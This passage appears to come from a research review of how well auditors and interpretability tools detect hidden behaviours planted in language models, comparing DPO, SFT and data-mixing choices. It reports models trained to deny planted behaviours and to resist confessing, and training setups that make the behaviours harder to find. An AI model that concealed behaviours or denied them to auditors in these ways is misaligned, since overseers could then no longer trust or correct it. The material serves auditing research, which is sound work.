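| 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B | 35.5% | 58.0% with control of the raw prompt |
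| Preferences for owls and Fanta in a small Llama | 37% and 33% | 70% and 100% with token probabilities and the earlier model |
| 33 narrowly trained models | 39% | 91% with activations and the earlier model |

Having the earlier version helped most, and access to the weights without it helped less. In AuditBench, where the agent had no earlier version, tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points. Some tools distracted the agent with false leads. One that pushed the models towards honesty produced particularly convincing false alarms by making them admit to faults they didn't have.

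Most outsiders have neither the model's weights nor its earlier version. Users of a closed chatbot can save its answers before an update and compare them with its answers afterwards, but they need the sample sizes given above.

### Narrow training leaves clearer traces

The high success rates may not carry over to ordinary training. Minder and colleagues' models had trained on thousands of texts about one subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. Keeping that subject slightly active lowers the loss on every training example, so the models learned to keep it active even when processing unrelated web pages. When the researchers removed this constant signal, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the signal was a form of overfitting.

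When Minder and colleagues applied the same method to ordinary chat tuning, they found few or no traces. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also weakened the traces, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents generally failed to identify the subject of the training. A preference dataset such as UltraFeedback covers a huge range of topics, and any shift in stance is a by-product, so training on it probably leaves traces closer to those of chat tuning than to those of the narrowly trained cake models.

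Mixing unrelated text into the training data doesn't reliably hide a preference. Kocher and colleagues still found relevant tokens when there was twice as much unrelated text as narrow text. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made eight comparisons between training with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Adding the unrelated data made the planted behaviour clearly harder to read in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

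Planted preferences can also be harder to find than those that arise from ordinary training. Researchers usually design them to appear only in special circumstances, and sometimes train the model to deny them. Bhatia and colleagues measured a shift towards neutral answers after SFT on WildChat, which nobody had tried to hide. The shift was 38 percentage points on immigration, large enough that a tester who asked about that topic could detect it with a few dozen answers from each version of the model.

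### Whether the training method matters

None of these studies shows that shifts from preference-based training are harder to detect in general than shifts from SFT or pretraining. Szablewski and colleagues come closest to testing this. They planted three behaviours in small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models: belief in false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They trained each behaviour using DPO, SFT on example answers, and SFT on documents describing the behaviour, each with and without unrelated data. They made a seventh version by rerunning OLMo 2's own DPO stage with part of the preference data altered.

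A behaviour is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often. They then tried four tools that read or alter activations. One, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. With its help, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on average, but in 10.8% for the versions with altered preference data. Those versions also scored lowest or nearly lowest with a second tool, though a third detected the Italian food preference in them fairly well.

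This is evidence that a preference planted inside realistic preference training can be hard to detect. But those versions differed from the rest in two ways, because they used DPO and spread the behaviour through a full post-training dataset. The versions that received DPO separately afterwards were not consistently easier or harder to detect than the SFT versions. Without a version that altered OLMo 2's own SFT data, the experiment can't separate the effect of preference training from that of realistic data. The researchers expect behaviours planted earlier, such as in pretraining, to be even harder to detect, but they didn't test this.

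They also found a case in which SFT hid a behaviour better. They fine-tuned fresh models (students) on answers written by the models with planted behaviours (teachers). Students of the teachers that had received DPO separately showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but the investigator identified it in only 6.0% of attempts. This may be because the teachers' answers read like ordinary chatbot text and lack the odd style of specially written training data. SFT on another chatbot's answers is common.

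Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that models with planted biases stay closer to their starting point after DPO than after SFT. Their evidence is mixed on whether this makes the bias harder to see. They used DPO instead of the original SFT to retrain 80 models that made decisions by a hidden rule. The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with one tool, perhaps because SFT had damaged the originals.

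They then audited 163 models in which they had planted a bias, so that the models' medical answers were biased by a patient's race, gender or age. The chance of finding the bias depended heavily on its type, and race was the easiest to find and age the hardest. Auditors who had only the models' answers did best when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Models that had kept more of their original abilities revealed more about a race bias but less about a gender bias.

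AuditBench planted behaviours using two kinds of SFT, and those learned from documents were easier to find than those learned from example conversations. It then used either SFT or preference-based training to stop the models from confessing, and preference-based training was more effective. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received SFT against confessing. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received preference-based training against confessing. Preference-based training can thus make a model better at concealment when it rewards concealment, but AuditBench did not test whether an ordinary preference trained in this way leaves fewer traces.
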